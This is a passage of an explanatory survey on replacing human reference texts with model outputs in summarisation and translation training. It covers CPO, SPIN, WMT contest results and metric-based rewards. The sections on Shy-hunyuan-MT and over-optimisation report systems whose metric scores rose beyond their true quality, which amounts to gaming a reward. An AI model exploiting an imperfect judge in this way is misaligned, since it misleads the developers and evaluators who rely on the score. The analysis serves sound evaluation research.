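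Length probably explains more. Liu and colleagues divided the research papers into three groups by length and compared the model judges' scores. The human lead on informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. On coherence, the models were slightly ahead on the shortest papers and behind on the others. Reddit posts and news articles are shorter than almost any research paper, so if the trend holds, the human lead on them should be small or absent, as the older studies found. Longer documents leave more room for omission, which seems to be the models' most common failure in practice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who commented on inaccuracies in AI summaries of patient records reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts.

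In some fields the human writer also knows things that the source doesn't contain. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, 2026) split discharge summaries from 200 hospital stays into single facts and looked for each one in the earlier clinical notes. The notes supported only 18.8% of the facts in physicians' summaries, compared with about 65% of those in summaries by two models. A discharge summary also records decisions about medication and follow-up that the physician makes at the end of the stay, so a fact missing from the earlier notes isn't necessarily wrong. A model that reproduced every supported fact would still miss about four-fifths of the physician's summary.

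Even among the supported facts, the models' choices differed from the physicians'. The general-purpose model, Llama 3.3, included slightly more supported facts than the physicians did, but only a third of the ones physicians had picked. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and newer ones may choose better. But choosing well requires judging what the next doctor needs to know, and the notes may not include that information.

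### Where the premise holds

Models' summaries of short, self-contained texts, such as news articles and forum posts, are clearly better than the scraped references. By early 2023, an OpenAI model already matched paid writers at summarising short news articles. Current models are probably at least as good, but readers' tastes differ so much that there may be no single answer to whether they are better than paid writers.

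In medicine the results are closer, and most of them come from older models. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared specialists' answers to clinical questions, based on the research literature, with those of three models. Given all four answers to each question, other specialists who did not know who had written each answer preferred the expert's in 26 of 50 cases. Yet Anthropic's Sonnet, the best of the models, did not differ significantly from the experts on any score, and for correctness it scored 9.12 out of 10 against their 9.14. Sonnet worked from abstracts, while the experts could draw on full papers and their own practice. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, the AI summary got the higher average rating in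 25 of 70 cases.

On the best evidence there is, models don't summarise novels, laws, research papers or sets of news reports better than people do, except in fluency. Liu and colleagues queried their models between March and May 2026, so their results don't cover later models, which could close a gap of roughly half a point or less on a five-point scale. As of that spring, a developer would have lost very little by discarding the XsSum references, but replacing the official summaries of EU law with a model's would, by these ratings, have meant discarding the better summary in about two-thirds of cases or more.

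## Can model outputs replace human-written references in training?

Translation models can improve by training on other models' translations, and even on their own. The best-known evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who introduced contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) in January 2024. Their training results are better supported than the claim that motivated the work, that models often translated better than the people who wrote the references. The method still depends on people, because the metrics that choose between translations were trained on human ratings.

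### Were the references really worse?

Xu and colleagues compared human translations with those of GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model from their earlier work. For each direction between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, they used 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a multilingual collection. They scored the translations with two quality-estimation metrics, KIWI-XXL and xCOMET. These metrics are models trained on human ratings to score a translation against its source text, without a reference.

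| | KIWI-XXL score | Beats reference | xCOMET score | Beats reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | | |
| Reference | 85.3 | | 88.8 | |
| ALMA | 88.3 | 73% | 92.7 | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 79% | 94.7 | 54% |
| **Out of English** | | | | |
| Reference | 87.9 | | 94.4 | |
| ALMA | 85.6 | 42% | 93.1 | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 87.3 | 49% | 94.2 | 38% |

The models have an advantage only when translating into English, and the paper's example of a bad reference suggests why. A Chinese sentence means that someone called Martelly has been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) for the fifth time in four years, but the English reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." GPT-4 and ALMA both gave the council's full name and mentioned the selection, so Xu and colleagues consider the reference flawed for omitting them.

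But FLORES-200 consists of English sentences that translators put into the other languages. The English "reference" is therefore the original, and the Chinese "source" is the translation. The English almost certainly means that this was the fifth electoral council formed under Michel Martelly, who was Haiti's president. The Chinese translator seems to have misread it. GPT-4 translated the Chinese accurately and so repeated the mistake, while the supposedly flawed reference was right about Haiti.

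A metric that compares the English with the Chinese gives the English original a lower score for anything the Chinese translator added or got wrong, so the into-English results can't show that models write better than human translators. Out of English, where the references are human translations, the references had the highest average score on both metrics, and neither model beat them in half of the comparisons.

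The WMT texts on which Xu and colleagues later tested their model give the premise better support. The English references there are real translations, yet GPT-4's output averaged 82.6 on KIWI-XXL and the references 80.1. But automatic metrics of this kind may underrate less literal human translations, as the results of the 2026 contest suggest.

The reversed pairs are still poor training material, because a model that learns to turn the long Chinese sentence into those eight English words learns to leave things out. Replacing such references makes sense even if no model translates better than a human.

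### How contrastive preference optimisation works

For each source sentence, Xu and colleagues scored the human reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's by averaging the two metrics. They made the highest-scoring translation the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, and ignored the third. Human references seem to have supplied between 17% (for German) and 27% (for Czech) of the winners, and the two models supplied the rest.

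Training on these pairs uses a simplified version of the DPO loss plus an imitation term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big] \; - \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

The first part of the CPO loss is the DPO loss without the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO has to keep two models in memory and run both on every pair, whereas CPO needs only the model being trained. The second part is the SFT loss on the preferred output.

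The imitation term penalises making the winner less likely, which DPO allows. The two outcomes in the earlier worked example had the same DPO loss, but the CPO loss is 3 points lower for the one in which the winner became more likely.

To justify dropping $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, Xu and colleagues imagine running DPO from an ideal starting model, $\pi_w$, which always produces the winner. Let $a = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)^\beta$, $b = \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^\beta$ and $c = \pi_w(y_l \mid x)^\beta$. Because the ideal model gives the winner a probability of 1, the DPO loss on one pair becomes

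$$-\log \frac{ac}{ac+b} = -\log a - \log c + \log(ac+b).$$

The term $-\log c$ doesn't depend on the model in training, so the CPO derivation leaves it out. Since $c$ is at most 1, what remains is no larger than $-\log a + \log(a+b)$, which is the first part of the CPO loss. Lowering that part lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

The proof is less sound than it looks. A model that gives the winner a probability of 1 has none left for the loser, so $c$ is zero and the term Xu and colleagues leave out is infinite. Their experiments are a better argument for CPO. Adding the imitation term to ordinary DPO also improved translation, so CPO's main advantage over that combination is that it uses fewer computing resources.

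### What the training changed

Xu and colleagues made ALMA-R by updating only 12 million of ALMA's parameters, about 0.1% of the total, in a single pass over 22,000 pairs. The table gives average scores on the WMT test texts for the same five languages.

| | Into English: KIWI-XXL / xCOMET | Out of English: KIWI-XXL / xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 81.5 / 86.7 | 82.7 / 92.8 |
| SFT on the winners | 82.0 / 88.4 | 82.4 / 92.5 |
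| DPO | 81.4 / 86.6 | 82.1 / 92.3 |
| CPO (ALMA-R) | 82.4 / 89.1 | 85.7 / 94.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.6 / 89.4 | 83.8 / 93.2 |

By these scores, CPO made a fairly small model almost as good as GPT-4 at translating into English and better than GPT-4 at translating from English. DPO slightly lowered all of the model's average scores.

Xu and colleagues describe the benefit of SFT on the winners as marginal. It didn't improve translation out of English, but for translation into English it achieved about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% on xCOMET. The reversed FLORES pairs may explain the difference. When the target was English, the winners often replaced references that didn't match their sources, so imitating them was already an improvement. The references for translation out of English were sound, so most of the benefit had to come from the contrast between winner and loser.

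That contrast depended on the rejected translations being good. In one test, the researchers replaced them with damaged copies of the preferred ones, made by deleting words at random and switching neighbouring words. For translation out of English, the xCOMET score stayed at its starting value of 92.8, while nearly two-thirds of the gain survived for translation into English. A model learns little from rejecting garbled sentences it would never write, and more from rejecting a fluent translation that omits a detail.

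Both models' outputs also seemed to matter. Removing ALMA's translations from the pool noticeably hurt translation from English, and removing GPT-4's hurt translation into English.

### The same metrics at every stage

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and xCOMET at every step of this experiment, to judge the references inadequate, to choose the preferred translations and to score the trained model. A bias that the metrics share, such as one towards literal translation, would make the references look worse than they are. If the model then learned that bias, the metrics would score the change as an improvement.

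Xu and colleagues recognised this problem and tested for it. Picking winners with KIWI-XXL alone raised the xCOMET score for translation out of English from 92.8 to 94.0, and picking them with xCOMET alone raised the KIWI-XXL score from 82.7 to 85.4. These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two metrics come from the same family and probably share many of their mistakes.

BLEURT, a metric from outside that family, is a better check. It compares a translation with the human reference. The model's score rose from 74.0 to 74.8 for translation into English and from 75.0 to 76.0 for translation out of English. By this measure, the model moved closer to human translations, even though most of the preferred translations it trained on were machine-written.

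The researchers also point out that SFT and DPO used the same pairs and failed to raise the metrics reliably. They argue that if a metric's bias were easy to exploit, those methods would have exploited it too, so CPO's gains must be real. But a method too weak to raise the score can't show whether the score is open to exploitation, and CPO may have been the first method strong enough to test this.

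The most direct evidence comes from four bilingual raters, who scored 400 Chinese–English items from 0 to 6 without knowing which model had produced each translation. ALMA averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R averaged 5.16. ALMA-R's translation was better in 37.5% of cases, worse in 22.2% and tied in the rest, so the improvement in that language pair looks real. However, the raters never saw a human translation, so their scores don't measure whether model outputs were better than the references. They also rated only translations into English, where better targets alone could account for much of the gain.

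By contrast, BLEU, an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation out of English and barely changed for translation into English. Xu and colleagues take this as a reason to stop using BLEU. They are partly right, since a model can improve while using different words from the reference. But if BLEU fell only because ALMA-R moved away from poor references, it should have fallen most for translation into English, where the references scored worst.

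The training data also included a small set of pairs in which people chose between translations by GPT-4 and Google Translate. Adding these pairs made almost no difference to the scores. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the many ties and possible bias among the raters, and mention cases in which they themselves thought GPT-4's translation was better. The result is weak evidence against human labels, because only about 1,600 pairs had a clear preference and the final scores came from the same metrics used to choose the rest of the data. A human preference that those metrics didn't share was unlikely to raise the scores.

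ALMA wrote only 31% to 46% of the preferred translations, depending on the language. Most of the others came from GPT-4, a far stronger model, and metrics trained on human ratings picked the winners. ALMA had also been trained on human translations, including some from FLORES-200. CPO gave most of the target-writing to models, but the judging still depended indirectly on people.

### Training without GPT-4 or the references

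*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this outside help was necessary. It repeated the experiment with the same base model and source sentences, then changed where the candidate translations came from.

In one version, ALMA wrote all the candidates, producing 50 translations of each sentence for xCOMET to score. The researchers chose winners that scored higher than ALMA's ordinary translation and losers that scored lower. After CPO training, its xCOMET score rose from 87.8 to 89.4 into English and from 91.9 to 92.7 out of English. When the candidates also included GPT-4's translations and the human references, the scores had reached 90.0 and 92.8. ALMA could therefore supply almost everything it needed for training, although it still relied on xCOMET to judge the translations.

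Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then varied the quality of the winners and losers across nine datasets. The best results came from winners that scored about 5% above ALMA's usual output and losers about 10% below it. Wider gaps made training less effective, which agrees with the earlier finding about damaged losers. With this tuning, the scores rose to 89.6 and 92.9. These scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers appear to have picked the best dataset using the same test texts they report results on.

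Using only ALMA's translations also avoided most of the drop in overlap with the references' wording. Training with all three sources lowered the score for translation out of English on chrF, a character-matching metric, from 49.5 to 47.7, much as BLEU had fallen for Xu and colleagues. With ALMA's outputs alone, the score was 49.0. Oddly, it rose to 50.7 when the researchers kept GPT-4's and ALMA's outputs but removed the human references from the training pool, even though chrF measures overlap with human references.

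Some details differ from the original study. Leaving out ALMA's own translations made no real difference to xCOMET scores for translation out of English, while leaving out GPT-4's lowered them the most. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not have people rate any of the translations, so their results show only that a model's own outputs are nearly as useful as GPT-4's for raising a metric, which may not be the same as improving translation.

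The study's result that is hardest to reconcile with the case against references comes from training in which the same source's translation is always marked as preferred. The table gives the xCOMET scores after training.

| | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 87.8 | 91.9 |
| SFT on references | 88.0 | 92.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4's translations | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| CPO, reference always wins | 82.0 | 87.0 |
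| CPO, GPT-4 always wins | 89.7 | 90.5 |

GPT-4's translations were better targets for imitation when translating into English, while the human references were better when translating out of English. We would expect this if the references' problem was mainly the reversed direction of the FLORES texts. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers dropped any sentence for which the fixed winner had no lower-scoring rival, so the two sets contain different sentences.

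CPO, by contrast, seriously damaged the model when the human reference was always the preferred translation. Every reference in those pairs had scored higher on xCOMET than the rejected translation, so by that metric the labels were correct. Training the model to imitate the same references did no harm. A likelier explanation is that every preferred translation came from a person and every rejected one from a machine. The model could then widen the gap between them by avoiding anything that resembled machine translation, whether or not it was a mistake, and CPO doesn't use the starting model to limit such changes.

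### When the human answer always wins

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a well-known training method, always treats the human answer as the winner, and it has worked on other tasks. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In each round, the current model answers the prompts in an SFT dataset, and the researchers train a new version to prefer the dataset's answers to the model's, using a loss very similar to DPO's. The new version then writes the losing answers for the next round.

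SPIN needs no judge because it always labels the dataset's answer as better than the model's. This works as long as the dataset's answers are better. As the model improves, its answers become harder to tell apart from the dataset's, and once the two are indistinguishable, the model can learn nothing more from the pairs. Chen and colleagues prove that their training objective reaches its optimum only when the model reproduces the distribution of the dataset's answers.

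SPIN therefore trains a model only to match its references. If the model already translated better than the people who wrote them, SPIN would train it to translate worse. CPO has no such built-in limit because it can treat the reference as the rejected output, but it needs a way to tell when the reference is worse than a model's output.

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter chat model and used 50,000 prompts from data it had already trained on. Its average score on standard benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, whereas more SFT on the same data either failed to improve the score or lowered it. So a model that has stopped learning from its references by imitation may still learn from contrasting them with its own outputs. A developer who wants to replace the references because SFT has levelled off could try this contrastive training first.

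However, the experiment provides little evidence about reaching human level, because the answers that Chen and colleagues describe as human-annotated came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT wrote. The preferred answers were therefore already model outputs, and SPIN was training its model to match ChatGPT.

It is hard to be sure why SPIN succeeded where CPO with fixed human-written winners failed. Keeping the previous version of the model in SPIN's loss may have helped, since it limits how far the model can drift in each round, but the two methods were also tested on different tasks.

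Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) argue in *SGPO* that SPIN's fixed answers can differ too much from what the model would write itself. In their method, the model revises its own answer, and the revision becomes the preferred answer. They describe this as self-improvement without external preference data, but the model first has to learn to revise from examples written by GPT-4 Turbo, which was given the reference answers and told not to exceed their quality. The method therefore still relies on references and a stronger model, but at an earlier stage of training.

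### Choosing by coverage

Whether a human translation wins also depends on what the judge measures. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce omissions and invented content by choosing winners with a word aligner, which matches words in the source to words in the translation. Its coverage score is the percentage of source words that have a match.

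For each sentence, Wu and colleagues compared a human translation with one by ChatGPT and one by DeepL, a commercial translation service (or Google Translate for Icelandic). They labelled the translation with the highest coverage as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Most of the preferred translations came from ChatGPT, and a large share of the human translations were rejected. Wu and colleagues see this as further evidence of quality problems in human translations, but coverage is a poor measure of quality in general. A translator who replaces an idiom with a natural equivalent may leave several source words without a match, while a stiff word-for-word translation will score well.

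After DPO training on about 20,000 pairs, the model seemed to leave out less. Three volunteers compared it with the original ALMA on 100 difficult Chinese–English sentences. They preferred the new translation in 40% of cases and the old one in 11%, and the share of translations with no omission rose from 56% to 80%. Over the full test set, BLEU rose slightly and COMET, a learned metric, fell slightly.

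The test on difficult sentences is biased towards the new model. Wu and colleagues picked the sentences on which ALMA had scored lowest. Some of those scores were low by chance, so almost any other reasonable model would look better than ALMA on those sentences. The new model's advantage shrank as they added easier sentences. They take this as a sign that training helped most on hard cases, but the way they picked the sentences would produce the same pattern.

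The disappearance of complete omissions and inventions is harder to dismiss, and it has some value even if average quality stays the same. But losing on coverage only shows that a human translation is less literal or less complete, so a developer who discards it may be discarding the better translation.

### People score the machine-built references

None of these studies had people compare the selected model outputs with human translations. The 2026 WMT contest did, through the entry by Kanojia and colleagues that served earlier as a yardstick for the human translators. They built it as a set of pseudo-references, model outputs used in place of human-written references, because most of their language pairs had no human translation. They intended it for evaluation, and nobody trained a model on it, but they chose the translations much as one would choose winners for training.

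Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, producing about 80,000 candidates, which were then scored by quality-estimation metrics. The first attempt combined the rankings of two metrics and selected about 145 translations in the wrong language. Of the 198 selected for Kazakh, 54 were not in Kazakh, and nearly all of those were in fluent Russian. The metrics measured whether a translation matched the source and read well, so a good Russian translation could score well even when the target language was Kazakh.

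Kanojia and colleagues fixed this by adding a language detector and subtracting a large penalty from the score of any candidate in the wrong language. They also switched to a single main metric, MetricX, because its scores had matched human ratings from the 2025 contest most closely. Even so, MetricX's choice between two translations of the same passage had matched people's choice only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

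Human raters gave the resulting entry a score of 75.8, and it ranked thirteenth of 44 by passage. Its quality depended heavily on which model produced the selected translation.

| Source of the selected translation | Passages | Human score | Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry on the same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| One of five open-weight models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 |

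Gemini did about equally well on both groups, so the second group was no harder to translate, and the loss came from the selection. Gemini's translations averaged about 83 over all these passages, 7 points more than the set chosen from the work of seven models, including Gemini. With a judge this unreliable, choosing from a larger pool of candidates gave a worse result than using one strong model throughout.

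MetricX's mistakes favoured TranslateGemma, an open translation model from Google. MetricX gave it the best average score of the seven models, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but human raters gave the selected TranslateGemma documents 54 on average, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5's and 81 for Gemini's. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models on the same kinds of metric, which would make the metric overrate their translations.

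The pseudo-references worked about as well as human translations for ranking translation systems. On 1,363 passages that humans had also translated from scratch, the researchers ranked 30 systems by how closely their wording matched the pseudo-references, and again by how closely it matched the human translations. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the first ranking's agreement with human ratings was 0.83 and the second's was 0.82. The pseudo-references were somewhat biased towards GPT-5.5, though, which had written 23% of them. It matched them more closely than any other system did but came only eighth in the human ratings.

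Bad references do more harm in training than in ranking, where their effects largely average out. A model trained to imitate the same set would learn from the bad translations as well as the good ones, and about a third of the passages came from the group that scored 17 points below Gemini.

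## What happens when an automatic metric picks the winner?

Training against an automatic metric can produce a strong translation system, but the metric then tends to overstate how strong it is. The clearest example is Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led the automatic rankings in the 2025 WMT contest. People rated 15 of the language pairs in which it had come first, and it tied for first in only two. It was still the best small open system in ten pairs.

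### How human ratings get into a metric

CometKiwi, the family of metrics that includes KIWI-XXL, starts from a multilingual language model that takes the source and the translation as input. Developers then adjust the model so that its scores match ratings that people gave to earlier translations. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{metric}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x,y) - h)^2\big],$$

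where $f(x,y)$ is the metric's score for translation $y$ of source $x$, and $h$ is the human rating. On a 100-point scale, scoring a translation 40 when people gave it 90 adds 2,500 to the loss, while scoring it 85 adds only 25. Training therefore mostly teaches the metric to separate bad translations from good ones, rather than good ones from slightly better ones.

xCOMET and MetricX also learn from human ratings, including detailed error annotations, and can compare a translation with a human reference when there is one.

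The human judgements behind these metrics are often years old and concern other systems. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that the 2022 version of CometKiwi learned from the ratings of the 2017 to 2019 WMT contests and one further collection. The systems in those contests were much weaker than today's language models. If they never made a certain kind of mistake or produced a certain kind of good translation, the ratings contain no examples of it. Later versions can use later ratings, but they will always lag behind the newest systems. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) proposes training metrics on error annotations written by language models, which could shorten the lag but would also weaken the link to human judgement.

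GEMBA prompts a general-purpose language model to score a translation, with no training on ratings. People set the standard through the wording of the prompt, so a developer can change it in minutes, but the quality of the scores is limited by how well the model knows the two languages.

Both approaches are better at ranking whole systems than at ranking individual translations. In the 2025 evaluation task, Lavie and colleagues found that large language models were best at judging which system was better. On individual passages, however, simple measures of similarity to a human reference, such as chrF, beat both the language models and the trained metrics. The researchers found this surprising and could not fully explain it. A developer who has discarded the human references can't use these better-performing measures to choose winners passage by passage.

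### How Tencent trained its system

*Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on translations by DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma, with more weight on those that automatic metrics scored highly. The methods section instead mentions WMT data from 2015 to 2024, so the training set may have contained both.

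They then used reinforcement learning. For each source text, the model wrote a group of translations, and each translation $i$ received a reward

$$r_i = 0.2\,\text{BLEU} + 0.4\,\text{xCOMET} + 0.4\,\text{DeepSeek},$$

where the last term is a score from DeepSeek-V3 acting as a judge. Training made a translation more likely if its reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below, in proportion to

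$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four translations earn rewards of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.90. The mean is 0.84 and the standard deviation is about 0.037, so the values of $A_i$ are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. If the rewards were ten times closer together, the values of $A_i$ would be the same. Reward differences too small to indicate a difference in quality can therefore influence the model as much as large ones.

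Zheng and colleagues trained a second model, with the same reward, to choose one of five candidate translations or combine them into a new one.

Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), which covers the public models from the same project, adds that the DeepSeek judge used prompts adapted from GEMBA, and that Tencent also used CometKiwi and GEMBA to filter the fine-tuning data. For most language pairs, WMT's automatic ranking averaged five scores: xCOMET, CometKiwi, MetricX, and GEMBA run with two different language models. Four of the five came from metric families that Tencent had used in training or filtering. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some entrants had optimised for the metrics used, and said that human ratings would replace the ranking.

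### What the human raters found

The table shows some of the human results for language pairs in which the automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first. A range such as 8–12 means that the ratings could not reliably separate the systems in those places. The ranking includes the human translation where there was one.

| From English into | Human ranking | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
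| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Apart from the last row, Shy-hunyuan-MT's record is impressive for such a small model. In eight of the thirteen language pairs where it ranked first automatically and was rated out of 100, it scored above Gemini or within four points of it. Kocmi and colleagues also had a translation researcher re-annotate 40 Serbian documents, marking both errors and unusually idiomatic passages. About 3.5% of Shy-hunyuan-MT's words were in idiomatic passages, the same as Gemini's, compared with about 1% or less for GPT-4.1. This is weak evidence because there was only one annotator, but it counts against the idea that training on metrics must make translations stiff and literal.

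How much of this quality came from reinforcement learning is unknown. The paper by Zheng and colleagues gives only automatic scores for the finished system, and nobody had people rate the model before and after that stage. Learning from DeepSeek's translations could account for much of the model's strength.

The paper also says that the system came first in all 31 of its language pairs, but its own table puts the system at 11.5 for Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. The organisers had used only chrF++, a variant of chrF, for Bhojpuri because nobody had established that the trained metrics worked there. People gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 1.7 points out of 100 for Bhojpuri, the lowest score of any system they rated. But chrF++ put it first for Maasai, where people ranked it sixth, so measuring overlap with a reference doesn't guarantee a sound ranking either.

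Kocmi and colleagues say only that training on metrics "may" explain the gap between the automatic and human rankings. They point to similar drops for other systems that used metrics in training or to choose between candidate outputs. Laniqo chose outputs this way, and the English–Czech scores show how large the distortion can be. For MetricX, scores closer to zero are better.

| | xCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX | GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | People |
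|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Czech** | | | | | |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| **Egyptian Arabic** | | | | | |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.388 | 0.658 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Command A | 0.238 | 0.533 | −8.5 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

xCOMET and CometKiwi both gave Laniqo a higher score than Gemini, while people scored it more than 22 points lower. The GPT-4.1 judge came close to the human scores for all three Czech systems.

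### The wrong kind of Arabic

The Egyptian Arabic result has a different cause. WMT had asked for the spoken dialect, but Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents. They don't name Shy-hunyuan-MT as one of them, but its score is hard to explain otherwise. Eight other systems also scored below 4, including two that tied for first in English–Ukrainian. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.96, far higher than for most languages, as one would expect if they all applied the same simple rule.

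Quality-estimation metrics usually get no label for the target language, which also helps to explain why they chose Russian translations when the target was Kazakh in the 2026 pseudo-reference experiment. In Egyptian Arabic, no system beat Shy-hunyuan-MT on any of the three trained metrics. The two language models that judged with GEMBA had the target language in their prompt, and both ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT seventh. That was closer to the human ranking, but they still gave the system about 75 points out of 100.

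Training against metrics probably didn't cause this mistake, because Command R7B and Aya Expanse 8B, which the organisers ran as released, also made it. But a reward that is just as high for the wrong dialect doesn't train a model to stop using that dialect.

An Egyptian reader would understand most of these translations, but they scored 3.2 because they were not what WMT had asked for. Someone had to decide that dialect mattered, and the metrics could not have reflected that decision, however accurately they predicted older ratings.

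### When a higher score stops meaning a better translation

Over-optimisation means training against an imperfect judge until its score keeps rising while true quality stops rising or falls. The standard early experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models to imitate its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small models' scores went on rising after the large model's score had peaked and begun to fall. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed

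$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the judge helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly its errors catch up. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, quality peaks at $d \approx 4.5$ and is back at its starting level by $d \approx 12$. Penalising the model for drifting, as Tencent did, did not give better true quality for the same amount of drift in these experiments. It worked much like stopping earlier.

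*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a quality-estimation metric as the reward, and the reward rose while translations got worse. The metric gave high scores to some plainly wrong outputs, such as translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language. The researchers added simple rules to detect and penalise these errors, which made training work again.

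Both studies used models that are now old, and a better metric should postpone the peak. But Tencent had a similar problem in 2025. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* says that models tended to produce repetitive text late in reinforcement learning, which could make training collapse. xCOMET and the DeepSeek judge were evidently not enough to prevent this, so the developers added a penalty for repetition.

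The human results show that Shy-hunyuan-MT's metric scores were too high compared with those of other systems. It is less clear whether the system was over-optimised to the point where training was making its translations worse, because people rated only the final version. Training may have stopped well before translation quality peaked, in which case the translations had improved even though the scores were inflated. To find out, Tencent would have needed human ratings of several versions saved during training.

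### Picking between good translations

A metric can also be a poor judge even when no model has been trained to score well on it. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic judges could pick the best of eight translations, a task much like choosing winners for training. The test used about 200 passages each for English–Chinese and English–Russian, with translations and human ratings from the 2025 contest.

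The trained metrics picked the best translation between 11% and 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. For comparisons between two translations, the researchers took the share of pairs that a metric ordered as people did and subtracted the share it ordered the other way. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and the best metric scored 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian.

Language models did better when they compared translations two at a time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 0.21 and 0.23 for Chinese and about 0.3 for Russian. They picked the best translation about 36% of the time for Russian but only about 20% of the time for Chinese, which was hardly better than the best metric.

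The human ratings are part of the problem. In the 2025 contest, the correlation between annotators was only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.36 for English–Russian, so even a perfect judge would often have seemed wrong. But this disagreement can't explain why language models beat the metrics on the same ratings. The pool of translations may help explain it, because many entrants had already used metrics to train their systems or choose their outputs. If all the translations were produced or chosen to score well on a metric, that metric can't do much to identify the best one.

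Newer models might also have seen the published ratings during training, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-4o-mini is older than the contest and still scored 0.17 and 0.22.

### Omissions, context and bad transcripts

Metrics do penalise large omissions. When Kocmi and colleagues cut the last quarter from human translations, the average CometKiwi score fell from 0.55 to 0.45. In Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 0.125 higher than Command A on the same metric. The figures come from different texts, but they suggest that a shared blind spot can affect the score as much as cutting a quarter of the translation.

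Small omissions are harder to detect, especially for judges that mark errors by highlighting words in the translation, because missing text leaves nothing to highlight. WMT's 2026 format for automatic error detection has a separate field for rating omissions as none, minor or major.

Automatic metrics are also weak at judging context. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), reviewers compared metric scores with human judgements and found that the two agreed in most cases. The exceptions involved register, coherence across a paragraph and words whose meaning depended on context. The metrics also tended to favour literal translations. One literal translation made little sense unless the reader knew that the text was about a purse. People scored it very low, but the metrics scored it much higher than the reviewers expected.

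Metrics also score translations as if their inputs were correct. For speech, the source is an automatic transcript, so a system that translates what the speaker actually said can lose points where the transcript is wrong. Errors in references can distort the scores of metrics that use them. When Kim and colleagues put typing errors into 30% to 90% of a reference, MetricX's score for an unchanged translation fell by an average of 8 points on its 25-point scale. In training, such errors could lower the reward for a good translation.

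Lavie and colleagues list further weaknesses that researchers found using specially written test cases. Automatic metrics gave high scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source, showed systematic gender bias, and matched human ratings poorly for languages with little training data.

### Defences and what they cost

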